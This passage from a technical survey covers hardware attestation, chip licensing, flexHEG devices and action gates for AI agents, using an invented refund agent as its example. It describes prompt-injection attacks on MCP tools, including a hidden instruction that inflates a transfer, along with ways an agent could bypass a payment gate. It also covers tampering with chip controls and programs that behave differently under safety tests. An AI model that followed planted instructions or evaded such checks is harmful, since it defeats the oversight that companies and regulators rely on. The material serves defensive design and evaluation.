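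For busier services, TLSLatch has a batch mode that removes the gate. Both sides record the key shares they see, and every few seconds the client asks for one report on all of them. Throughput rose to 2,894 requests a second, or 94% of ordinary TLS. With a five-second interval, each report covered 11 to 18 connections on average, and the oldest connection in a batch waited 4.4 to 4.7 seconds for confirmation. Because the client has already sent its data by then, batch mode can reveal that a customer's message went to the wrong machine but cannot prevent it. It therefore suits a service whose clients already trust the provider and mainly want a record.

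### When the agent is the client

The refund agent also opens its own connections, for example to the payment service, which may require evidence before it accepts a refund. In an ordinary TLS handshake, only the server has to present a certificate, but the server can request one from the client, and the client can put evidence in it.

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses another problem with clients that use SGX enclaves, which is that an enclave's evidence does not cover the program that calls it. If the refund company kept only the payment credential in an enclave, an altered agent program outside could use the genuine enclave to pay any refund, and the enclave's evidence would still pass. PRA-TLS adds evidence about the calling program, which the paper calls the "client application". The enclave is the TLS client and the verifier is the server.

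1. The server sends a random value in its ServerHello, which serves as the nonce.
2. The enclave passes the nonce through the calling program to a trusted background program, the Attester Daemon.
3. The daemon hashes the calling program's code and combines the result with the nonce. A TPM signs this value together with its record of the machine's start-up.
4. An enclave belonging to the daemon encrypts the nonce with a key that an enclave can derive only on the same machine and with the same developer's signature.
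5. The enclave that holds the credential derives the key for itself and checks that it gets the same encrypted nonce. If it does, the enclave puts the evidence into its certificate and sends it to the server.
6. The server compares the start-up record and the code hash with its reference values.

The encrypted nonce is meant to stop a relay attack in which an altered program collects evidence from a clean machine, because an enclave on another machine would derive a different key.

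Sasaki and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, to confirm that the protocol meets their security goals against replayed, altered, forged and relayed evidence. Their model treats the TLS connection as a secure channel and leaves out the handshake, so the result does not address the flaws that Sardar and colleagues found in the link between evidence and handshake. The protocol also relies on the operating system's kernel to measure programs correctly. SGX normally protects an enclave even from a hostile operating system, and PRA-TLS gives up part of that advantage to obtain evidence about the calling program.

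In the prototype, the handshake took a median of 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for ordinary TLS. The ordinary client had a certificate ready, while the PRA-TLS client created one each time, which took about 173 milliseconds. The delay would rarely affect an agent that keeps its connection to the payment service open, but it would slow every refund for an agent that opens a new connection each time.

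If the whole refund agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, the calling program is inside the TEE and the company can measure it along with everything else. PRA-TLS is therefore useful mainly for the smaller enclave design.

### Attestation between two agents

The refund agent might ask a warehouse company's agent whether a returned parcel has arrived. The refund company does not want to send customer records to an unprotected machine, and the warehouse company does not want to answer an impostor. So each side acts as both attester and relying party, with its own policy and reference values.

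TLSLatch ties the evidence to the connection by attesting both sides' key shares. The client's processor signs a hash of the client's key share, X, marked with the client's role, and the server checks it. The server's processor then signs a hash that covers the server's key share, Y, and the client's verified hash, and the client checks it before releasing any data. The role labels prevent an attacker from presenting evidence about one side as evidence about the other.

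Between two Hygon virtual machines, a 1 KB request and reply took 8.88 milliseconds with attestation in both directions and 6.10 with only the server attesting. TLS+RA took 10.33 milliseconds with attestation in both directions, and TNG with a nested connection took 30.80. Sheffer and colleagues' draft also allows both sides to attest, but the ProVerif analysis covered only attestation by servers, so it does not show how well any of the seven bindings works when both sides attest.

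One of the agents has to reveal details of its hardware and firmware first. Sardar warns that when a server attests during the handshake, a malicious client can collect such details without proving anything about itself. In TLSLatch's two-way mode, the client attests first, so the warehouse's agent would learn the refund agent's firmware versions before disclosing its own.

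## Letting the chip decide which workloads may start

The refund company might restrain its own developers with a workload check, in which the hardware checks whether a program is allowed before starting it. Most published proposals instead aim to let governments learn or limit what thousands of AI chips are doing. In those proposals, the untrusted party is the chips' owner, who has physical access to the hardware and can spend months trying to defeat the check.

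### What chips already refuse

Many AI chips already have secure boot, which blocks firmware without an approved signature. Some also have rollback protection, described in *Part II* of a study of controls on AI chips (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). A chip with this protection keeps a version number in secure memory and refuses firmware with a lower number, even if the manufacturer signed it.

Neither check examines the workload. A GPU with genuine firmware will run the refund agent, train a new model or simulate the weather. Intel On Demand comes a little closer to controlling workloads, because it keeps some processor functions locked until the customer buys a licence for them. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a commercial precedent for licences that a government or an AI developer could require.

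### Chip licences

In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, an AI chip runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence. This licence is a small digital file and has nothing to do with an export licence. It states an allowance of computing work, the identity number of the chip that may use it, and its own serial number, and the licence provider signs it. Much of the design comes from a 2024 paper by James Petrie. The chip would handle a new licence like this:

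1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key, which the manufacturer stored in memory that nobody can change. A counterfeit licence fails here.
2. It compares the identity number in the licence with its own permanent number, so an owner cannot use one licence on a thousand chips.
3. It compares the licence's serial number with that of the last licence it used, and rejects a lower one. It should also reject an equal one, or the owner could load the current licence twice.
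4. It runs at full capacity while a meter inside the chip counts the work.
5. If the allowance runs out before a new licence arrives, the chip throttles itself. It may shut down, run slowly or lose a single ability, such as fast memory transfers.

The chip can do all this without contacting the provider, hence the name "offline licensing".

Suppose the provider wants to allow 30 days of running at 1.5 GHz, which is 1.5 billion clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) per second. The allowance is

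1.5 × 10⁹ cycles per second × 86,400 seconds per day × 30 days ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

Petrie favours cycles because they are fairly easy to count, hard to tamper with and roughly proportional to the number of operations in a training run. But an allowance measured in cycles has no fixed end date. An owner who speeds the chip up to 1.8 GHz uses it up in 25 days, and one who switches the chip off half the time can make it last 60 days. A thief who takes the chip on the first day gets nearly the whole allowance.

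The cycle count limits how much work a chip can do but doesn't show what that work is. If an imaginary chip can perform at most 500,000 operations per cycle, the licence permits at most 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which about 51,000 of these chips could reach in a month. A provider that licensed that many chips could not tell from the cycle counts whether the chips had trained one huge model, served millions of customers or spent much of the month waiting for data.

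A chip could also measure its energy use, its memory transfers or the data it exchanges with neighbouring chips. Several meters together are harder to falsify than one, but they still leave doubt about what the workload is. Heavy traffic between chips, for instance, may come from training a large model or from running one.

An allowance that expires unless renewed is more dependable than a remote stop signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal. But an owner who blocks a renewal only loses the use of the chip.

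A licensed GPU would give the refund company's system another way to fail. An outage of the key server mainly affects restarts, but a running agent would slow or stop if the licence provider were down when the GPU's allowance ran out. Larger allowances make this less likely but give the provider less control.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A cycle meter can enforce only simple limits. Petrie and colleagues propose a more adaptable system, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It adds a small computer, the guarantee processor, between an AI chip and everything outside it. This processor can read the data and instructions passing in either direction, and can encrypt and sign data. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips.

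An owner could use a flexHEG to prove a claim without revealing the details. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2 × 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ operations to a model. Their guarantee processors sign a receipt for each contribution. Another adds up the contributions, which total 9 × 10²³, and signs a statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations. A regulator can check the signature without learning the exact total or which chips did the work.

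The same device could enforce a rule by blocking any operation that would take the training run past 10²⁴. With claims alone, an owner can break the limit and face the consequences later. But Petrie and colleagues warn that enforced rules are technically harder than claims and give whoever sets them great power at little cost. They also describe a compromise, the binding commitment, in which owners place their own chips under a rule for a fixed time and cannot remove it early.

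To prove that no large training run took place, an owner would have to account for everything the chips did. The receipts for all workloads, plus the idle time, should add up to the data centre's full capacity, because a gap could hide an undeclared run.

The rules need updates as AI methods change. The guarantee processor would accept a new ruleset only if it were signed by parties chosen in advance, which could be the owner alone or a large majority of a group of states. It could also require an update every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

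Alternatively, a chip with an expired ruleset or licence could fall back on a simpler "baseline" ruleset instead of stopping. The baseline might allow any work on a small cluster whose outside connections are too slow for it to join a larger one. It might also allow workloads that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running a specific model with specific safeguards. The refund agent could probably continue under either exception. But nobody can reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it may stay open for the life of the chip.

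If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the deletion of all secrets, including the key that signs claims. The device could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne think visible signs of tampering are enough for claims about past work, because inspectors can find them. A promise about future work needs the stronger response, since an owner willing to break it openly would not care about leaving marks.

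David Dalrymple originally proposed a stricter design, in which chips would enforce an agreed ruleset without reporting to anyone, and the ruleset would forbid later updates that added surveillance. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think key parts of this design are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for permanent firmware to detect one. The group remains confident that some version of flexHEG can work.

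### How soon chips could have these controls

Building a guarantee processor into AI chips would give the best security but take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but a manufacturer that started in January 2027 would finish between 2030 and 2034.

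Two other routes are quicker. A company could replace a server's network card with one that also acts as the guarantee processor. Or a chip maker could issue firmware that needs a new authorisation from time to time, and an auditor could make each authorisation depend on evidence about recent work. Outsiders cannot introduce such firmware alone, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

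The nearest-term step is to run a checking program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU that manages the AI chips, and to use remote attestation to show which checking program is running. Petrie and Aarne name Mithril Security and EQTY Lab as companies using this approach to develop credible records of how a model was trained. The approach can be no more secure than the existing hardware it runs on.

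The refund company could use this approach now to restrain its own developers. A measured program in the confidential virtual machine would start a build of the agent only if two reviewers had signed that build. The key server would withhold the payment credential from any virtual machine without that program.

### Workload certificates

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how states could check each other's use of AI chips. One method they describe is the workload certificate, which is a signed statement of how a chip produced a result, unlike the certificates that vouch for keys. It might record that specific code and data produced a particular model, or that the model received a certain score on a safety test.

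A government might require developers to test how far a model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction before they offer it to millions of users. The certificates could support that rule like this:

1. Secure boot ensures that the chips run only approved system software.
2. The developer declares the model, code and data for the test.
3. The system software checks that the chips run what the developer declared, or signs a log that lets someone else check later.
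4. The chips run the safety test. With confidential computing, the developer does not see the questions and the tester does not see the model's weights.
5. The system software signs a certificate that contains the hash of the weights and the result.
6. When the developer wants to offer the model to the public, the system software hashes the weights again and looks for a certificate with the same hash and an acceptable result. If it finds none, it does not start the model.

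Further training or a new number format would change the hash, so the developer would have to repeat the test.

Developers might delete a certificate that recorded a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest several defences. The chip could keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued, or store them in memory that stays powered. Inspectors could compare the computing time on the certificates with the total the chips must have used. Chips could also reduce their performance unless they regularly received confirmation that the checking party had their certificates. This last option combines certificates with chip licences. Baker and colleagues call a chip that refuses forbidden workloads "compliance-locked".

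### Checking where a chip is

Export controls depend on where a chip is, and a chip can give evidence of its location without anyone knowing what it is running. O'Gara and colleagues describe a method in which a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with its private key and replies at once. The delay sets a maximum distance, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Using several landmarks can narrow down the chip's location.

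An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as a sign that the chip might be in a forbidden country. Making the chip seem closer is harder. Because internet traffic takes indirect routes, distance estimates from landmarks often use a signal speed well below that of light, and an owner with a private cable could send replies faster than that. Using many landmarks and repeating the measurements reduces this risk, but does not help if the owner copies the chip's private key to a device in a permitted country.

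The results are usually accurate only to the country level, which may not be enough near a border. Satellite signals could be more accurate, but ordinary GPS is easy to fake, and the data centre would need an antenna.

A flexHEG could go further and put the chip into a restricted mode when no trusted landmark answered. Whoever ran the landmarks could then disable a particular chip by ignoring its requests. To guard against this, Petrie and colleagues propose letting chips send anonymous requests and accept answers from landmarks run by several states.

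Knowing the chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A company in a forbidden country could rent the chip over the internet while it sat in an approved building.

### False declarations and split workloads

A dishonest developer could declare one workload and run another. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that only overwrites the weights with values calculated elsewhere. Another program might switch to a safer model whenever a question looked like part of a safety test. Developers could also disguise weights as ordinary data.

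One defence is to rerun random parts of the declared work on trusted machines and compare the results. Inspectors can also require the developer to feed in training data in a random order, which disrupts attacks that depend on a carefully arranged sequence. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that only a few experiments have tested these defences and that new attacks may emerge. They list recognising deliberately obscured code, weights and data as an unsolved problem.

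An honest declaration may still be incomplete. Some AI systems, called mixtures of experts, send each question to one or more of several neural networks. A developer could train each network separately, below the limit on operations, and combine them later. Because the networks barely communicate, the chips could not easily detect that they were parts of one system. Petrie and colleagues reply that smaller networks should make the combined system less capable and that regulators can set lower limits to account for this. They would also ask developers to report what each model is for, so that a regulator could notice many similar training runs happening at the same time.

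A user's intent does not always show in the computation. For example, a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues accept this limit and would combine chip checks with inspections, informants and ordinary intelligence work.

### Tampering and chips already sold

An owner can attack the check itself instead of feeding it false information. Petrie and Aarne describe replacing a chip's firmware, then disturbing the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature. An unprotected chip can then accept the false signature. Owners might also alter the meter, disable the throttling or extract the key used to sign claims.

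Existing hardware gives little reason for confidence. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. They think current AI chips probably could not withstand attacks by a determined state, and they suggest random inspections for signs of tampering. They also propose separate monitoring devices, such as power meters and taps on the network cables between servers, because engineers can design these for security without slowing the AI chip.

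A tap recording traffic at 100 GB per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples, and it could not read encrypted traffic without the key. A power meter gives only a rough idea of the work being done, and a small undeclared workload could fall within its margin of error.

Separate devices have the advantage of working with chips already in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and one estimate puts NVIDIA's shipments in 2023 alone at nearly 4 million. Millions more chips without special controls have entered use since then. A rule built only into new chips would not affect existing ones, and regulators would have to find the owners of those chips before they could inspect or modify them.

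### Privacy and control of the keys

Any check that reports on a company's work could expose trade secrets. The flexHEG proposal is to do the calculations on the device and release only the result. A chip could similarly delay its replies to a landmark so that they show only that it is in the permitted region. But Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of who owns each chip and where it is. These requirements remove much of the privacy in the original idea.

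A signing key gives its holder power over everyone who needs the signature. The manufacturer normally holds the key for a chip's firmware, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that authority to another party. The holder of a licensing key could refuse to renew the license of a political opponent or a commercial rival. This revives the old dispute over trusted computing.

The designers propose to divide the power to license workloads, and the risks depend on how many governments must sign. If a licence from any one of five governments is enough, no single government can shut a chip down, but the most lenient one can approve anything. Requiring three of the five to sign prevents a lenient government from approving a dangerous run alone, but it also lets three governments together shut out a fourth. A baseline ruleset limits the damage by guaranteeing every owner some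 use of the chip.

Baker and colleagues suggest another option, in which the owner would keep a few designated chips that sign licences for all the rest. The checking party would watch everything those chips send, so it would know about every licence but could not veto any.

States could also do without enforced rules. Petrie and colleagues argue that checks which only verify claims give states no coercive power they lack today. In their simple game-theoretic model, major states would keep to an agreement if they detect cheating early enough that the cheater's chance of winning the race is at most 75%, believe uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and do not value winning far above the existing balance of power. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, and nobody knows the true probabilities. Enforced rules would not bind every state permanently either,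 since a country that can make its own chips can leave the controls out.

### What exists at the end of 2026

| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and signed firmware | Shipped | Unapproved firmware, but not ordinary workloads |
| Intel On Demand | Shipped | Certain processor functions without a paid licence |
| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence | NVIDIA has announced that some foreign customers must use it | Reports describe location tracking, not refusal |
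| Confidential safety tests | The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined | Nothing by themselves |
| Workload certificates | A limited open-source version exists; the comprehensive version is a proposal | Forbidden workloads, if combined with licences |
| flexHEG | ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the design study, which mentions a prototype that measures power use; the full device is a proposal | Any workload that breaks the ruleset |
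| Licences for AI chips | Proposed | Full-speed use without an allowance |

The strongest pressure for change comes from chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, aims to keep advanced AI chips from reaching China and other restricted destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

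Supporters of the Chip Security Act emphasise location checks. According to a congressional committee's summary, reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill requires location verification, makes chip makers report credible signs of diversion and orders a study of further safeguards. The committee's text is looser than that summary. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition of "chip security mechanism" that covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's premises. ZDNet Korea likewise reports that the bill does not force companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and that the Commerce Secretary may waive parts of it.

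Rehman objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled audit and argues for random or short-notice inspections. Baker and colleagues also rely on random inspections to find tampering.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

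NVIDIA's next step lends some support to Foster's account. In early December, it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports the announcement but gives no evidence of how well the software resists a dishonest operator.

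Eastland also reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill with few changes. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would try to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, which location checks cannot detect. Neither was law at that point, although Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips, using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law.

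## Checking each action before it takes effect

A chip licence or a released key determines whether an agent may start, but not whether it should pay a particular refund six hours later. By then, the agent has read messages from hundreds of strangers, and a manager may have changed the refund rules. The evidence from startup is still accurate, but it doesn't reflect those messages or any rule change.

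Permissions that a company grants once can also become outdated when the agent's tools or model change. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent a list of functions. A company may review a server once and add it to a list of approved servers. Das points out that the server can add a function after the review, which the agent can then call even though nobody has checked it. A new version of the model may also attempt actions that the previous version never tried, even with the same tools, permissions and prompts.

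An agent can pursue a legitimate goal by illegitimate means. AGNTCY, an agent infrastructure project, argues in its blog post *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that this remains possible when permissions belong to the agent rather than to the task.

### Describing one action

To check a single refund, the company needs an exact description of it. This invented record uses a selection of the fields that Das proposes:

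```
agent:           refund-agent-27
model:           build-4.2.0
tool:            customer-payment-api
function:        issue_refund
arguments:       amount 500 USD, customer 18422, order 7731
purpose:         customer refund
destination:     payments-prod
policy version:  481
nonce:           b81f09c2...
expires:         10:42:17
gate:            refund-gate-1
```

The function needs its own field because one tool may offer both a harmless lookup and a deletion. The destination also needs one because a request that only simulates a payment on a test system can make a real payment on the live one. The policy version shows which rules the company applied, and the expiry time prevents anyone from using an old approval. The last field names the action gate that may carry out the refund.

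Software hashes the whole record. Everyone involved has to write the record in the same way, because "500" and "500.00" have different hashes.

### A design with two checks

Das's Internet-Draft *Computation Is Not Authority* gives the clearest account of how to check such a record. It is still an individual draft that no IETF working group has endorsed, and Das has pending patent applications on parts of the design. Revision 02, from September 2026, expires on 13 March 2027 unless a newer revision replaces it first.

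The design has a validator, which decides whether to approve an action, and a separate action gate, which carries it out. Das wants the validator to run in protected hardware such as a TEE. A refund would proceed like this:

1. The agent proposes the refund. The system holds the proposal, and no money moves.
2. The validator compares the record with the company's policy. It can also take the agent's attestation result into account.
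3. If the refund is acceptable, the validator signs a record of its decision and issues an approval that works once. The approval contains the hash of the proposal, the policy version, an expiry time and the name of the gate.
4. The program that presents the approval to the gate proves that it holds a particular secret key. A thief who copies the approval but not the key cannot use it.
5. The gate hashes the refund it is about to pay and compares the result with the hash in the approval. It also checks the other fields again, along with whether anyone has used or revoked the approval.
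6. In a single step that nothing can interrupt, the gate marks the approval as used and allows the payment.

The second check is there because, between steps 3 and 6, somebody can alter the request in transit or the policy can change while the request waits for a manager. If the company can run its whole policy at the gate at the moment of payment, the separate approval adds much less. The two-step design is most useful when the decision is slow or happens on another machine.

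If the gate crashes in step 6 after it marks the approval as used, nobody may know whether the customer got the money. Das suggests several remedies, the simplest of which is an idempotency key. This is a unique number sent with each payment, which lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and pay only once.

### The test program

Das published a Python program that carries out this sequence. Its main test is a 50-dollar refund under a policy that permits refunds of up to 500 dollars. The policy requires extra assurance, such as a person's approval, for refunds of 250 dollars or more, but the program doesn't simulate those steps. Each proposal is valid for ten seconds.

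All 58 tests passed. In one group, the program approves a refund, changes a single field such as the destination, the function or the arguments, and confirms that the gate refuses the changed refund. In another, 100 attempts to use the same approval arrive at nearly the same time, and exactly one succeeds.

Das also timed 5,000 runs on an ordinary Intel server processor. The two checks together took a median of 0.39 milliseconds, and 95% of the runs took less than 0.46. These times don't include network delays or the payment itself.

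The tests cannot show that the design resists an attacker who controls the server. The validator, the gate and the program that holds the key all run as ordinary Python code, so an intruder could alter any of them. The attestation result is an input that the test sets to pass or fail. Das acknowledges these limits. He adds that nobody has formally proved the code correct and that it cannot coordinate used approvals across several data centres. He roughly estimates that checks in protected hardware would take 1 to 20 milliseconds, but he did not measure any.

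### A refund that changes after approval

Suppose the validator approves the 500-dollar refund in the record above. The gate would refuse it in each of these cases:

| What happens after approval | Field that fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the amount to 5,000 dollars | Hash of the proposal | The hash covers the arguments, so it no longer matches the approval |
| Someone presents the approval a second time | Record of used approvals | The gate marked it as used when it paid the first refund |
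| A manager changes the refund rules | Policy version | The approval contains version 481, and the current version is 482 |
| The request waits for a minute | Expiry time | The approval has run out |
| The agent takes the approval to a gate for system commands | Name of the gate | The approval is valid only at refund-gate-1 |

In the third case, the gate blocks the refund even if the new rules would still allow it. The agent has to propose the refund again, and the validator then applies version 482.

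The protection against replay does not prevent every duplicate refund. If the agent no longer has a record of the payment and proposes the same refund again, the new proposal has a new nonce and gets a new approval. To catch this, the validator has to check whether order 7731 has already been refunded.

Now suppose that customer 18422 returned a phone case worth 50 dollars and mentioned in her message that the phone had cost 500. The agent confuses the two amounts and proposes a refund of 500 dollars. The agent, function and destination are correct, the amount is within the limit, and the policy is current, so the validator approves the refund. Nobody alters it, and the gate issues it. The company loses 450 dollars even though every check worked as designed.

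The company can add a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the returned item. The validator has to get that price from the order database, because the agent would repeat its mistake if asked for it. This rule stops the error with the phone case, but not a refund for a coat that the customer bought and never sent back. A signed proof that a guardrail had inspected the request would not show that the refund was owed, since the guardrail could have made the same mistake as the agent.

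Human review of refunds is likely to work better if the company reserves it for a few of them, rather than every large one, and shows the employee the order beside the request. People who see many requests tend to approve them by habit, and Das argues that someone who accepts 93% of permission prompts is not really authorising individual actions.

### No way around the gate

The gate works only if no action can take effect without passing through it. If the refund agent's own program holds the payment credential, the agent can bypass the gate by writing a few lines of code that call the payment service directly. An agent that can operate a web browser might open the page where employees issue refunds and issue one there.

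Das lists other ways to bypass the check, including a system command, a second plug-in that does the same job, and a direct change to a database. He concedes that a software library cannot prove that every path goes through the check. The company has to establish this by examining its whole system, and has to do so again whenever someone adds a tool.

The most effective measure is to keep the payment credential away from the agent. In the machine check described earlier, the key server released this credential to the agent's virtual machine. With an action gate, the key server should instead release the credential to the gate, which the company can run in a separate small enclave or virtual machine. The agent can propose refunds by any route, but only the gate can pay them. The company should also block the agent's access to the employees' refund page.

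### Where to put the gate

Das describes several possible positions, four of which show the main trade-offs. A tool dispatcher is the program that receives the model's tool calls and passes them to the tools.

| Position | What the gate can examine | How a refund could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool dispatcher | The agent, the function, every argument and the stated purpose, for all tools | The agent calls the payment service directly or through a browser |
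| Signing key held in an enclave | The payment instruction it has to sign, with the amount and the recipient | The payment service accepts another key or an ordinary login |
| Payment service | Each payment as it arrives, plus the record of earlier ones | Somebody pays through a different service |
| GPU's output path | Whatever the model produces, before any other program receives it | Ordinary software, without the model, issues the refund |

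The dispatcher is the easiest to build and covers file deletions and emails as well as refunds, but it also has the most ways around it.

A signing key is much harder to bypass, as long as the payment service rejects unsigned instructions. This suits cryptocurrency wallets, where a payment without the right signature has no effect. However, the enclave may have little information about the reason for a payment, so it relies on the validator for that. It also needs persistent storage for a record of used approvals.

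A payment service sees every payment that passes through it, including the ones employees make by hand. But it usually belongs to another company, which is unlikely to check the refund company's approvals. The refund company may only be able to get simple limits on the credential, such as a maximum amount per refund.

For a gate at the GPU, Das proposes holding the model's output in protected memory until the gate releases it. This could keep confidential data from leaving the GPU, but it would work poorly for checking refunds because the gate would have to recognise a refund in raw output and would not have the order records. The test program includes this position only as a label on a simulated action, so it gives no evidence about real GPUs.

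The refund company would do best to enforce the detailed policy in an enclave that holds the payment credential, and to set limits at the payment service that can contain the damage if the enclave fails.

### Protecting tool calls

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in how the 2024 version of the MCP standard handles hostile servers. A server can claim any ability, and the agent cannot check the claim. A server can also send the agent's model a prompt labelled as coming from the user. Finally, servers are not isolated from one another, so text from the refund company's order-lookup server could lead the agent to call the company's payment server.

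The proposed remedy is AttestMCP, an addition to the protocol. A certificate authority signs a list of what each server may do, and each message carries a nonce and a short code that shows which server sent it. Prompts from servers carry a label, and data may pass from one server to another only if the user agrees. Despite its name, AttestMCP does not involve hardware attestation.

The researchers ran 847 attack scenarios against five servers with three models from 2024. Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time when the agent called its tools directly, 52.8% with MCP and 12.4% with AttestMCP. AttestMCP's check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds if the agent had already checked the server's certificate.

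Maloyan and Namiot report that 8.7% of attacks that spread between servers succeeded against AttestMCP. In a separate test, they report the same figure for a strict mode that forbids all data flow between servers, which let the agent complete only 61.8% of its ordinary tasks. AttestMCP's stated default, which asks the user, let 31.7% of attacks through and completed 87.4% of tasks. Maloyan and Namiot do not explain why the first result matches the strict mode instead of the default, so the overall figure of 12.4% may be too favourable to the default. They also assumed that users read each request carefully, and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

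For the refund company, AttestMCP would make it harder for a compromised order-lookup server to trigger a payment. It would not detect altered software on a server with a valid certificate, so the company would need hardware evidence for that.

Omega, the research system mentioned earlier, does use protected hardware. It puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). SEV-SNP can divide such a machine into privilege levels. In Omega, a small monitor has the highest level, the program that checks actions has the next, and the agents have the lowest, so the agents cannot read or change the checking program's memory.

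The agents have no direct network access, so every message to a tool or another agent has to go through the checking program. This blocks most of the detours described above for agents inside that machine. Policies can limit which servers an agent may contact, which functions and arguments it may use, and how many times it can call a function. They can also require the user's consent. A policy for the refund agent might allow issue_refund once per conversation, for at most $500.

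The researchers tested five types of attack, with 20 prompts for each type, and repeated the tests ten times. Between 90 and 100% of attacks succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds for the model to answer.

The fifth type resembles the mistaken refund. A user asks the agent to transfer 125 dollars, and the agent reads a hidden instruction to add 1,000 to the amount. Omega's policy cannot determine which amount the user wanted, so it requires the user to confirm the transfer. Bodea and colleagues mark this result with an asterisk because the attack fails only if the user notices the wrong figure.

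Blocking an attack also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its job. The best of three models made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use and 71.2% under attack. With the policies switched on, the figure under attack rose to 81%, partly because an error message from the checking program sometimes led the model back to its task.

These results come from tests with simulated tools, and the same team wrote both the attacks and the policies. The prototype also lacked the privilege levels and the measured start-up during the tests. The experiment therefore supports the policies, but it does not show that the program enforcing them would keep an agent from breaking in. A formal analysis with Tamarin covered Omega's attestation protocol, on the assumption that the underlying hardware reports were sound.

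### Messages between agents

The refund agent may also receive requests from other companies' agents. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) provides a common format for these messages. *BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that A2A's central logins are a single point of failure, and that different companies' logs can contradict each other after a dispute.

BlockA2A adds three layers. It gives each agent a decentralized identifier, a name the agent can prove it owns by using a key, without a central registry. It records a hash of each important step on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and nobody can rewrite unnoticed. Smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain, control what each agent may do and can withdraw a permission. None of the layers is a hardware mechanism, although Forough and colleagues include both BlockA2A and AttestMCP in their survey.

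Zou and colleagues report that most of the important security operations take less than a second. That delay might be acceptable for a refund, but it is slow compared with Omega's 40 milliseconds. They call the work a position paper under active development.

An agent can prove that it owns its identifier, but this gives nobody a reason to trust the agent. *AIP* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, notes that the receiving side still needs an outside authority to establish trust, and that few organisations have adopted these identifiers. *InterSAGE* (2026), the successor to BlockA2A from the same developers, replaces the blockchain with ordinary cryptography so that agents can also work on small devices and on networks cut off from the internet.

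### Chains in which each agent vouches for the next

Suppose a customer's shopping assistant asks a marketplace's agent for help with a torn jacket. The marketplace's agent contacts a refund agent, which sends a payment request to a finance agent. Each agent runs in a TEE and checks the evidence from the agent that contacted it.

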